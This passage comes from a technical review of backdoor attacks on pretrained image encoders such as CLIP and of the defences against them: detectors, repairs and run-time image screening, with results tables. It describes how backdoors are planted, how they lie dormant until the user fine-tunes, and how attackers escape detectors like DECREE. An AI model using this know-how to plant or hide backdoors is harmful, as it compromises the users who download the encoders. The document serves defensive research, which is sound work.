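Clean fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger, so the training loss doesn't directly penalise the backdoor. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of changes that improve the encoder's performance on the user's images. It should therefore survive best when those changes are small, and three sets of tests are broadly consistent with this.

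Li and colleagues tested CTRL with SimCLR on CIFAR10, comparing training only the classifier with fine-tuning the full model. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 67.3% to 65.1% at a test-time trigger strength of 50, and from 86.3% to 71.7% at a strength of 100. It also raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The encoder had already learned from the same kind of images, so fine-tuning probably changed it little.

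BadVision survived a similarly mild test. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the backdoored CLIP encoder for three passes over 30,000 clean photographs from Flickr, and the ASR fell from 100% to an average of 94.2%. The similarity of triggered pictures to the target fell from 0.85 to 0.79, which was still enough to control most captions.

By contrast, the Latent Backdoor Attack's success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer, according to Jin and colleagues, who cite the attack's original 2019 paper. That attack assumes that some of the network stays frozen, so users can't rely on full fine-tuning to remove a backdoor designed to survive it.

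### A backdoor that fine-tuning activates

Jin and colleagues built Poison-then-Hide, an attack whose backdoor is dormant when the attacker releases the encoder. It becomes active after the user fine-tunes the whole network on clean images.

They compared it with earlier attacks by fine-tuning encoders on RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite photographs with 45 classes. The target class was "parking lot", which an encoder without a backdoor would assign to about 2% of pictures by chance. FAB and Hibernated Backdoor are earlier attacks that also aim to become active during fine-tuning.

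| Attack | ResNet-50, before fine-tuning | ResNet-50, after | CLIP, before fine-tuning | CLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 97.3% | 22.4% | 99.96% | 2.0% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0% | 12.3% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Latent Backdoor | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.1% | 6.1% | 60.4% |

After fine-tuning, the encoders backdoored with Poison-then-Hide classified 92.9% (ResNet-50) and 95.1% (CLIP) of clean pictures correctly, so the project would look successful to the user. The CLIP result is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±15 points over five runs.

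Poison-then-Hide's highest ASR, 97.8%, is less impressive because it comes from a two-class task on tissue images, where about half of the images already belonged to the target class, "no tumour". FAB and Hibernated Backdoor both reached about 97% on the same task. On house numbers, all three attacks had an ASR of 52 to 54% after fine-tuning. The advantage of Poison-then-Hide is therefore clearest on the aerial photographs and with CLIP.

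The attacker needs a small set of labelled pictures from a task like the user's, but they don't have to come from the same dataset. Jin and colleagues prepared the attack with RESISC pictures and then fine-tuned on UC Merced, another collection of aerial photographs that also includes parking lots. The flip rate, which leaves out pictures already in the target class, was 87.5% for ResNet-50, 48.9% for CLIP and 39.7% for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The backdoor also worked when the user fine-tuned on tissue images from some hospitals and tested on another, with flip rates of 71.8% for ResNet-50 and 40.5% for DINOv2.

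The attack failed when the change in image style was larger. Jin and colleagues prepared it for photographed house numbers, and the flip rate was 45.2% when the user fine-tuned and tested on such photographs. When the user worked with handwritten digits instead, the flip rate was 0.04%, although the ten classes were the same and clean accuracy was 99.4%. The attacker therefore has to know roughly what the user's images look like, as well as their classes.

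More training data didn't remove the backdoor. In one test the user had about 200 times as many pictures as the attacker, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still 55.3%. The backdoor disappeared when the user's data contained clean, correctly labelled copies of all the pictures the attacker had altered. When it contained three-quarters of them, the ASR was 7.2%. Users can't arrange this deliberately, since they don't know which pictures the attacker altered.

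Users who update only a few parameters may be exposed too. In a single run on one small network, the ASR was 55.0% after LoRA, which trains small added modules, was used to update 2.5% of the parameters. Jin and colleagues did not test prompt tuning, and state that their mathematical analysis doesn't explain why fine-tuning brings the backdoor back.

### Defences against the dormant backdoor

A check before fine-tuning can miss a dormant backdoor because the encoder barely reacts to the trigger at that stage. Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and DECREE on five ResNet-50 encoders before and after fine-tuning on RESISC. DECREE flagged none of them at either stage. Neural Cleanse flagged one, after fine-tuning, but it did not rank the attacker's target class among the five most suspicious.

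They also tried to repair the encoders with Fine-Pruning, which removes channels that clean pictures hardly activate, and MIMIC, which trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder. The table shows the ASR immediately after each repair and again after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Repair | ASR after the repair | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None, encoder as released | 0.01% | 87.1% |
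| Fine-Pruning of the released encoder | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Fine-Pruning after the user's fine-tuning | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC on the released encoder, clean reference | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC on the released encoder, pruned reference | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC after the user's fine-tuning, clean reference | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC after the user's fine-tuning, pruned reference | 2.9% | 25.1% |

For repairs to the released encoder, the middle column is almost meaningless because the backdoor was already dormant. The last column shows whether the repair worked. MIMIC did best when the user repaired the encoder after fine-tuning and had a clean encoder to imitate, but such a user could often have used the clean encoder from the start. Pruning after fine-tuning cut clean accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%. Further fine-tuning restored the accuracy but raised the ASR from 20.1% to 47.6%.

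MARTINI reconstructs triggers and trains the model to resist them. It lowered clean accuracy by 30 points but left the ASR at 99.9%, and after clean fine-tuning the ASR was still 81.5%. Jin and colleagues describe the tested model as fine-tuned, but its starting figures match those they give elsewhere for an encoder whose backdoor they had not yet hidden. The test may therefore be weak evidence about the dormant version.

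DeDe screens incoming images instead of repairing the encoder. It rejected 79% of clean images with ResNet-50 and 89% with CLIP, which would make either system unusable. Of the triggered images it let through, 96% were still classified as the target class with ResNet-50 and 66% with CLIP.

CLIP-Inspector, which reconstructs a trigger and uses it to repair the model, was the only clear success. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and cut the attack success rate to 2.15%, about the level of chance, with clean accuracy at 95.1%. Because all five models had a backdoor, the test does not measure the false alarm rate. The method works only on CLIP, not on ResNet-50 or DINOv2.

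### Laboratory attacks and real incidents

Jia and colleagues call their attacks on Google's encoder and CLIP real-world case studies, but they altered their own copies, so their results don't suggest that the files Google or OpenAI published contain a backdoor. Li and colleagues, Liu and Zhang, and Jin and colleagues also planted the backdoors they measured. Jin and colleagues have published their code but not their backdoored encoders.

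These experiments show that a user could inherit a working backdoor from a downloaded encoder, but not whether anyone has distributed one to unsuspecting users, or how often. Finding out would require searching encoders already in circulation. A lack of complaints from users would be weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and someone who sees a single triggered image mislabelled may take it for an ordinary mistake.

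## Checking and repairing an encoder before use

A user who downloads an encoder has its weights and can run any picture through it. The user rarely has the training data, so usually can't use a method like PatchSearch, which looks for poisoned pictures in that data. The user also doesn't know whether the encoder was attacked or, if so, which class the attacker chose. Labelled pictures may be scarce too, and many older defences need them to recognise a wrong answer.

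The user then has only the encoder and whatever clean, unlabelled pictures they can find. Most repairs that researchers have tested on encoders need a few per cent of the encoder's training data. For an encoder trained on CIFAR10, 4% is 2,000 pictures, but for CLIP it would be 16 million, from a collection that OpenAI has not published.

MNTD, a method designed for ordinary classifiers, checks a model for backdoors using a second classifier trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues rule this out for encoders because it would take too long. MNTD would need 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders, and they cite a figure of 48 hours to make one backdoored encoder. At that rate, making the backdoored encoders alone would take one machine about 11 years.

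### Neural Cleanse needs the attacker's class

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to a possible trigger. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, does this for a complete classifier *h*. For each class *t*, it searches for a mask *m* and a pattern *p* that together form a trigger *e*:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(h(x\oplus e),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is the classification loss, which is low when pictures with the trigger get the label *t*. The second is the sum of the mask's entries, which favours small triggers. Getting a classifier to label every picture a truck normally takes a large change to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor for trucks.

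Neural Cleanse then looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. If *s*ₜ is the size of the trigger for class *t*, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k-\mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

The denominator measures how far a typical class lies from the median. The constant puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation, so an index of 2 means roughly two standard deviations from the median.

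Suppose a classifier has ten classes. The triggers for nine of them have sizes of 70, 75, 80 and so on up to 110, and the tenth has a size of 20. The median size is 87.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5, which Neural Cleanse multiplies by 1.4826 to get 18.5. The tenth class therefore has an index of 67.5 / 18.5 = 3.6, well above the threshold of 2. If its trigger had a size of 60, the index would be 1.5 and Neural Cleanse would not flag the class.

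To check an encoder with Neural Cleanse, the user first has to build a classifier on it that includes the attacker's class. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a BadEncoder-style backdoor aimed at the digit one. On a classifier for house numbers, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 2.18. On classifiers for STL10 and traffic signs, built on the same encoder, the index was 1.23 and 1.49. Neither task has a class for the digit one, so there was no unusually easy class to find. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence about the encoder than about the classifier tested.

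Zero-shot use has no trained classifier to scan. A user could run the scan with the class descriptions as the classes, but would still have to guess the attacker's target class and include it.

### DECREE searches without classes

Feng and colleagues proposed DECREE, which does not use classes. It relies on the way BadEncoder crowds the embeddings of triggered images together. Feng and colleagues measured the average similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR10 images, with and without the trigger.

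| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

DECREE therefore searches for the smallest trigger that makes all embeddings alike, wherever they end up:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i\oplus e),\,f(x_j\oplus e)\big)>0.99$$

Here *N* is the number of pictures in a batch, and the mask is 1 where the trigger completely replaces a pixel. (The paper prints the mask the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would make the search enlarge the trigger.) DECREE divides the size of the trigger it finds by the largest size possible for such a picture, and reports a backdoor if this score, called PL¹, is below 0.1. A solid patch covering a tenth of the picture would score 0.1.

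DECREE finds a smaller trigger than BadEncoder's square because the encoder has learned only part of the square. The score is about 0.04, even though the full square covers almost a tenth of a small picture, which seems close to the threshold. A square covering 19% of the picture still scored only 0.05. Colour made more difference than size, and green and purple squares scored 0.08.

The main test of DECREE covered 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones, including ImageNet encoders and versions of CLIP. DECREE caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders with a backdoor aimed at captions instead of a reference image. A check took 15 to 20 seconds, and the search worked with as few as 50 pictures, which didn't have to come from the encoder's training data.

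These figures are impressive, but Feng and colleagues kept only the BadEncoder attacks that worked almost perfectly. The false alarms also matter, because if one published encoder in a thousand had a backdoor, a detector with these error rates would flag about 18 clean encoders for every backdoored one.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a loss term that pushes the embeddings of triggered pictures apart. At one setting, this raised the score from 0.056 to 0.14, enough to escape detection, but lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 69.9%, a drop some attackers would accept. DRUPE weakens detectors more generally by making the embeddings of triggered and clean pictures similarly distributed.

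### Why DECREE misses faint triggers

Feng and colleagues also ran DECREE on three attacks that poison the training data, and *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* added a fourth in 2024.

| Attack | Trigger | DECREE score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | White square | about 0.04 to 0.06 | Caught |
| CorruptEncoder | Patch | about 0.08 | Caught |
| SSL-Backdoor | Patch | about 0.23 | Missed |
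| CTRL | Frequency pattern | about 0.23 | Missed |
| BLTO | Faint optimised pattern | above 0.1 | Missed |

A low score is good evidence of a patch trigger, because it means that a change to a small part of the image overrides everything else in it, and very few clean encoders behave that way.

A high score is much weaker evidence about a faint pattern. Covering the whole picture does not by itself give such a pattern a high score, because mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1. Blending 5% of a pattern into every pixel counts the same as a solid patch over 5% of the picture. On a mid-grey picture, this blend can shift each pixel by about 6 levels out of 255, roughly what CTRL does at test time. A faint trigger could therefore score about 0.05, if the search found it.

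Two features of the search make that unlikely. Minimising the sum of the mask's entries tends to produce a few large entries and many zeros, as in a patch. The search also requires the embeddings of triggered pictures to have a similarity of 0.99. BadEncoder maps triggered pictures to a single point, but a poisoned training set only moves them among the pictures of the target class, which differ from one another. If the attacker's real trigger doesn't make the embeddings similar enough, the search has to find a larger one.

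The second reason would also explain why DECREE missed SSL-Backdoor, whose trigger is an ordinary patch. Feng and colleagues attribute the miss to the attack's low success rate, which was below 10% in their test. They designed DECREE for patches and regard CTRL as outside its scope.

Other detectors do no better on faint triggers. Using Neural Cleanse, Sun and colleagues measured an anomaly index of 1.34 for BLTO, well below the detection threshold of 2, even though the classifier included the target class. Neural Cleanse had already missed a frequency-domain trigger in Li and colleagues' tests. SSL-Cleanse adapts Neural Cleanse to encoders by grouping embeddings into clusters and reconstructing a trigger for each cluster instead of each class. Sun and colleagues measured an index of 1.56 for BLTO with this method, but they used their own implementation because no public code was available.

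Having the training data might not have helped. ASSET, a method for separating poisoned images from clean ones, flagged 5.4% of BLTO's poisoned images and 32.2% of the clean ones, which is worse than random selection.

AMDET, a detector that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Assimilation Matters* in November 2025, checks text encoders for trigger words, so its results don't apply to any of the three families of image trigger. Wang and colleagues also found features in the text encoder of OpenAI's official CLIP that act like a backdoor although nobody planted them, and AMDET needs an extra step to filter these out. Image encoders may have such features too, which would cause false alarms. Of the detectors that Jin and colleagues tested in 2026 on image encoders with dormant backdoors, only CLIP-Inspector detected them consistently.

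### Distilling a new encoder

A user who doesn't trust these checks can try to repair the encoder without first finding a trigger. One method is distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the output of another (the teacher). If the user distils the suspect encoder with clean pictures only, the training data contains no examples of its response to the trigger, so the student may learn only its normal behaviour.

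Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, compared ways of using distillation to mitigate backdoors in small encoders, with 5% of the clean training data. Their best teacher was the suspect encoder after some fine-tuning on the clean pictures. Their preferred student was a new encoder first trained on the same pictures without the teacher. The student learned to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in a picture each layer reacts most strongly. The table gives the results against BadEncoder, next to the attack success rate (ASR) that Jia and colleagues measured on a clean encoder.

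| User's task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after | ASR, clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 82.3% | 75.4% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| SVHN | 69.3% | 63.9% | 99.1% | 28.5% | 37.5% |
| STL10 | 76.2% | 67.2% | 99.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Han and colleagues report that distillation leaves the highest ASR on SVHN, which they attribute to its cluttered images. A simpler explanation may be that the remaining 28.5% does not come from the backdoor, since it is below the clean encoder's rate in the last column. If so, distillation removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, while lowering accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

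The student's starting weights affect how much of the backdoor survives distillation. The attack success rate after distillation, averaged over the three tasks, was 27.5% when the student began as a copy of the backdoored encoder, 17.5% when it began with random weights, and 15.3% for the preferred student, which had extra training beforehand. That extra training gained little with this teacher, since the preferred student was slightly less accurate than the one that began with random weights (68.8% against 70.2%).

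### MIMIC

MIMIC also starts from random weights, and it needs 4% of the clean training data. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, train the student with three loss terms:

$$L=L_{\text{copy}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda_2\sum_{l}\beta_l\left\lVert\frac{a_l}{\lVert a_l\rVert}-\frac{a'_l}{\lVert a'_l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

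The first term falls as the student's embeddings get closer to the suspect encoder's. The second is the ordinary contrastive loss, which teaches the student from the pictures directly. The third compares the attention maps *a*ₗ and *a*′ₗ of the two encoders at each layer *l*. (Jin and colleagues' tests on dormant backdoors reversed the roles, with the suspect encoder imitating a reference encoder.)

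When trained by copying alone, with only the first two terms, the student inherited a backdoor with an ASR of 69%, even though its training included no triggered pictures. The attention term prevents most of this, and its weights *β*ₗ set how much each layer counts. MIMIC chooses these weights by estimating each layer's mutual information with the final embedding, which is how much the layer's output reveals about that embedding. Later layers score higher on clean pictures, so they get more weight.

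The estimate stayed close to zero in every layer for triggered pictures. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that useful knowledge and backdoor knowledge are stored in different places. The result may instead be specific to attacks like BadEncoder. If all triggered pictures have almost the same embedding, no layer can contain much information about how that embedding varies.

MIMIC was compared with other repairs on BadEncoder, each using the same 2,000 clean images. The figures are averages over six combinations of encoder and task.

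| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the clean pictures | 68.2% | 17.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 69.6% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 69.3% | 32.5% |
| Unlearning the trigger that DECREE finds | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| Older distillation method (NAD) | 71.5% | 18.7% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% |

On average, MIMIC seems not to reduce accuracy, but its effect varies between tasks. Accuracy rose by about 7 points on SVHN and fell by 2 to 4 points on the other four combinations, a smaller drop than with most of the other repairs. MIMIC still worked when a quarter of the supposedly clean pictures carried the trigger, which is reassuring for a user who has to collect them.

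The trigger DECREE recovers is good enough to detect a backdoor, but training the encoder to ignore that trigger leaves most of the backdoor in place.

These tests of MIMIC and the older fine-tuning baseline used only white-square triggers, from BadEncoder and a strengthened version of SSL-Backdoor. The success of plain fine-tuning is also specific to these small encoders, as BadVision's faint pattern survived fine-tuning of CLIP.

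### Pruning and adversarial unlearning

Pruning removes parts of the network that the backdoor may depend on. Fine-Pruning removes channels that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that only the trigger uses them. ANP perturbs the network's weights and removes the neurons most sensitive to the change. CLP removes the channels most sensitive to their input and needs no images.

All three assume that the backdoor uses mostly separate neurons. Li and colleagues found that in contrastive encoders, the trigger and the target class tend to share neurons. Results are therefore uneven. For one encoder, ANP reduced BadEncoder's ASR to 26.8% on traffic signs but left it at 75.9% on STL10.

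Adversarial unlearning makes the network resist triggers in general. I-BAU, the best-known version, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner step looks for a single small change *δ* that makes the classifier *h* wrong on as many pictures as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights *θ* so that *h* classifies the pictures correctly despite the change. Because the loss uses the correct labels *y*ᵢ, I-BAU needs labelled pictures and a classifier on top of the encoder.

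I-BAU can greatly reduce an encoder's accuracy. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it on a small encoder with BadEncoder's backdoor, using 5% of the labelled pictures for the user's task. On STL10, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 12.4%, but accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.1%. On traffic signs, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 22.4%. The researchers suspect that this kind of training destroys features that the encoder learned without labels.

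### Repair by weight symmetry

Peng and colleagues' own repair relies on the fact that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the network's output.

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a very different one. For example, a network might have one input and two hidden neurons, each of which passes on positive values unchanged. The first neuron has an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 2, and the second has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of −4. For an input of 1, the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−4) = 2. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output. But averaging the original and swapped versions weight by weight gives both neurons an input weight of 2 and an output weight of −1, so the output becomes 2 × (−1)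 + 2 × (−1) = −4.

The repair makes a copy of the suspect encoder and reorders its neurons so that the two sets of weights match as badly as possible. It then connects them with a curve:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_{AB}+t^2\theta_B$$

Here *θ*_A is the suspect encoder and *θ*_B is the reordered copy, and both contain the whole backdoor. Training adjusts only the middle point *θ*_AB, using clean pictures and the encoder's original loss, until encoders along the curve work well on those pictures. Nothing in the training preserves the response to the trigger, so encoders between the two ends tend to lose the backdoor.

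Ordinary performance also drops there. The method therefore takes an encoder a quarter of the way along the curve, reorders its neurons to match the original, and trains a second curve between it and the suspect encoder. The point a quarter of the way along this second curve becomes the repaired encoder. The procedure runs twice.

Peng and colleagues support this with a theorem that the worse match between the ends of the curve raises an upper bound on the loss along it. The loss on triggered pictures need not rise with that bound, so the evidence comes mainly from the experiments, which used 5% of the training data.

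| Encoder's training data | Attack | User's task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | BadEncoder | STL10 | 76.7% | 71.1% | 99.7% | 4.4% |
| | | Traffic signs | 81.1% | 77.6% | 98.8% | 1.7% |
| | | SVHN | 63.1% | 64.1% | 98.7% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet | BadEncoder | STL10 | 94.9% | 87.0% | 99.0% | 3.1% |
| | | Traffic signs | 75.9% | 69.5% | 99.8% | 6.5% |
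| | | SVHN | 72.6% | 66.4% | 99.2% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR10 | CTRL | CIFAR10 | 84.7% | 82.3% | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 43.7% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.2% |

The two CTRL rows show that a repair can remove a faint trigger that DECREE doesn't detect. SSL-Cleanse did about as well, leaving the repaired CIFAR10 encoder with an ASR of 3.0% and an accuracy of 80.1%.

Peng and colleagues had no access to CLIP's original training data, so they repaired the encoder with about 120,000 captioned photographs from COCO. The repair lowered BadEncoder's ASR to 5.3% or less on every task, but its effect on accuracy depended on how much the task resembled COCO. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1% on VOC 2007, which contains similar photographs, but fell from 70.0% to 41.6% on CIFAR10. Repairing a general-purpose encoder with whatever images are available may therefore make it more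 specialised.

Reordering the neurons was essential for CLIP. An older method, which draws its curve between the suspect encoder and a fine-tuned copy without reordering, left the attack success rate above 96% on all five tasks.

### BLTO resists repair

Sun and colleagues tested three repairs on a CIFAR10 encoder with BLTO's backdoor.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.97% | 90.33% |
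| Pruning (CLP) | 85.12% | 87.57% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 80.26% | 56.87% |
| Distillation | 89.52% | 81.08% |

I-BAU reduced the trigger's success rate the most, but the trigger still worked more than half the time, and accuracy fell by nearly 11 points. That drop in accuracy is much smaller than those in Peng and colleagues' tests, probably because I-BAU used the whole labelled training set instead of 5% of it.

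Distillation also used the whole clean training set. A user with that much clean data could train a new encoder instead, so 81.08% is a poor result under conditions that strongly favour the defence. Pruning failed at a wide range of thresholds, not only the one in the table.

Han and colleagues' distillation study found the same pattern with 5% of the data. Distillation cut CTRL's ASR from 44.1% to 9.7% and DRUPE's from 76.7% to 11.4%, but BLTO's only from 52.5% to 41.0%. Han and colleagues suggest that BLTO's search ties the trigger to features with an ordinary meaning. If the trigger resembles the target class, as Sun and colleagues argue, clean pictures of trucks would activate some of the same features, and a student that learns to recognise trucks would also learn part of the backdoor.

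The encoder tests of MIMIC and the weight-symmetry repair did not include BLTO. Peng and colleagues repaired classifiers backdoored with Narcissus, another optimised trigger, and cut its ASR from 82.9% to 7.9%. But those classifiers were trained with labels, a setting where Narcissus is strongest and the backdoor is easier to separate from the target class.

A user who wants protection from triggers that detectors miss would have to repair every downloaded encoder, including the clean ones. When Peng and colleagues repaired encoders that had no backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 6.9 points with weight symmetry and by 3.0 to 7.7 points with SSL-Cleanse across six combinations of encoder and task.

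## Screening images at run time

A backdoor does nothing until an image with the trigger arrives, so a user can leave the encoder as it is and screen incoming images instead. This avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with repairing every encoder, but the screening has to work on each image, and the attacker may need only one to get through. A method's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of triggered images it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean images it flags.

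Researchers have looked for five signs of a trigger: an unusual mix of frequencies, an unusual embedding, a sudden jump in the embedding as parts of the image are removed, unusual attention patterns inside a vision transformer, and disagreement between the encoder and others the user trusts.

### An unusual frequency spectrum

The simplest check is to look for high-frequency content that ordinary photographs lack, which doesn't require running the encoder. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) do this by applying the discrete cosine transform to the image.

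A patch adds high-frequency content because it has sharp edges. For example, a row of four pixels that all have the value 100 has frequency components of 200, 0, 0 and 0. If a white patch raises the last pixel to 255, the components become 277.5, −101.3, 77.5 and −41.9. Triggers that cover the whole image often add high-frequency content too. Blending in an unrelated photograph makes neighbouring pixels differ more, and optimised noise consists largely of fine detail.

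Zeng and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish the frequency components of clean images from those of altered ones. The alterations were random blocks, noise, shadows and faint overlays of other photographs, which imitated triggers only in a general way. The network detected 98.5% of images with real triggers on average. Its accuracy figures imply false-alarm rates of about 2% on CIFAR10, 12% on traffic signs and 1.4% on a set of faces. A comparable network that used pixels detected only 1.4% of CIFAR10 images with white-square triggers, compared with 90.5% using frequencies.

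The detector needs training on ordinary images from the user's task. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR10 and used it on traffic signs, it flagged about 63% of the clean images. Further training based on 100 clean traffic signs lowered this to about 17%, but the detection rate for blended photographs fell from 96% to 46%.

These tests involved classifiers trained with labels. Since the detector never uses the model, the results should also apply to encoders attacked with similar triggers. The paper predates CTRL. CTRL's trigger uses component (31, 31), the highest frequency in a 32 by 32 image, which should stand out if the detector examines the colour channels. The lower frequencies that Yue and colleagues use would be harder to detect.

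An attacker can also optimise a trigger to avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues did this by smoothing the trigger after every step of the search. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the trigger had an ASR of 97.3% on a CIFAR10 classifier. Retraining the detector on images with this smooth trigger cut the ASR to 19.7%, and the detector then also caught 89% of images with other smoothed triggers. However, the defender must first anticipate smooth triggers and make an effective one to train on.

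### Unusual embeddings

SCAn, a method from *Demon in the Variant* (2019), looks for two groups of images within one class. It treats each embedding as the sum of a class centre and some random variation:

$$r=\mu_c+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,S_\varepsilon)$$

The covariance matrix *S*_ε describes how embeddings vary around their centre, and SCAn assumes it is the same for every class. SCAn estimates this matrix from a small set of clean images, then tests whether one centre or two fit each class better. If a classifier has learned to label dog images containing the trigger as trucks, the "truck" class may contain one group of real truck images and another of dog images with the trigger.

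In their paper on CTRL, Li and colleagues tested SCAn on a batch of 5,000 clean and 5,000 triggered images. The table shows the detection rate at three false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Patch, labelled training | Frequency trigger, labelled training | CTRL, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97.0% | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| 1.0% | 97.0% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| 2.0% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 28.0% |

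The two middle columns differ only in the trigger, so the frequency pattern alone accounts for a drop of 34 points at the strictest setting. Contrastive training accounts for another 35 points, because it mixes the triggered images with real members of the target class. Accepting more false alarms didn't help against CTRL. Activation clustering, which also looks for separate groups within a class, failed to identify CTRL's target class even when Li and colleagues supplied the labels.

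SCAn also needs enough triggered images to form a group. Half of the images in this test carried the trigger, whereas a real attacker might send only one. SCAn is therefore better suited to screening a large batch of past images than to judging a single new one.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, check one image at a time by running the encoder's work in reverse. They train a decoder to rebuild an image from its embedding and a few visible fragments. If a triggered cat has the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder should produce something unlike the cat. The score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction:

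$$\ell(x)=\big\lVert x-h_d\big(f(x),\,h_e(M\odot x)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here *f* is the suspect encoder, *M* is a mask that hides most of the image, *h*ₑ encodes the remaining fragments and *h*_d is the decoder. In most tests the mask hides 90% of the image during training and about 99% during screening, which forces the decoder to rely more on the embedding. DeDe's standard rule flags an image if its error exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training.

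The user needs unlabelled images to train the decoder, but these don't have to come from the encoder's training data. The table compares Hou and colleagues' results for a decoder trained on STL10 with those from Huang and colleagues' March 2026 re-test, which also used STL10.

| Attack | Detection, original | False alarms, original | Detection, re-test | False alarms, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
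| BadEncoder | 97.2% | 2.8% | 89.0% | 18.5% |
| DRUPE | 92.1% | 7.9% | 69.9% | 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, on a vision transformer | 72.1% | 27.9% | 55.1% | 28.0% |

In the original results, the detection and false-alarm rates add up to very nearly 100% for all three attacks. This suggests that Hou and colleagues report results at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. A user can't find that threshold without a set of images known to carry the trigger. The re-test also screened house numbers and traffic signs, which look different from STL10's animals and vehicles, so the decoder may have rebuilt even clean images of them badly.

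DeDe can detect some frequency-domain triggers. With the decoder trained on STL10, it caught 88.1% of CTRL's triggered images with 13.3% false alarms. But Hou and colleagues adjusted the method for this attack by hiding less of each image and adding random embeddings to the decoder's training. They made these changes because, in their tests, the embeddings of CTRL's triggered images were far from those of clean images. Li and colleagues, however, found the two mixed together. Someone who doesn't know which attack to expect wouldn't know to make these adjustments.

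### A sudden jump under masking

BackdoorIDS, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, needs only the suspect encoder and the image itself. It gradually removes parts of the image and tracks how the embedding changes. If the image is clean, the embedding drifts as more of the image disappears. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding depends almost entirely on that trigger and hardly moves while the rest of the image disappears. Once enough of the trigger is gone, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps.

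BackdoorIDS divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and hides them one after another in random order. It stops after about three-quarters of the squares, because the embeddings of clean images also change abruptly when almost nothing is left. It then measures the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the first *k* embeddings, with *k* = 5 by default, and multiplies it by a constant *s*:

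$$\text{radius}=s\cdot\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

The clustering algorithm DBSCAN joins embeddings that lie within this radius of one another if enough others are nearby. BackdoorIDS accepts the image if the whole sequence forms one cluster and flags it otherwise.

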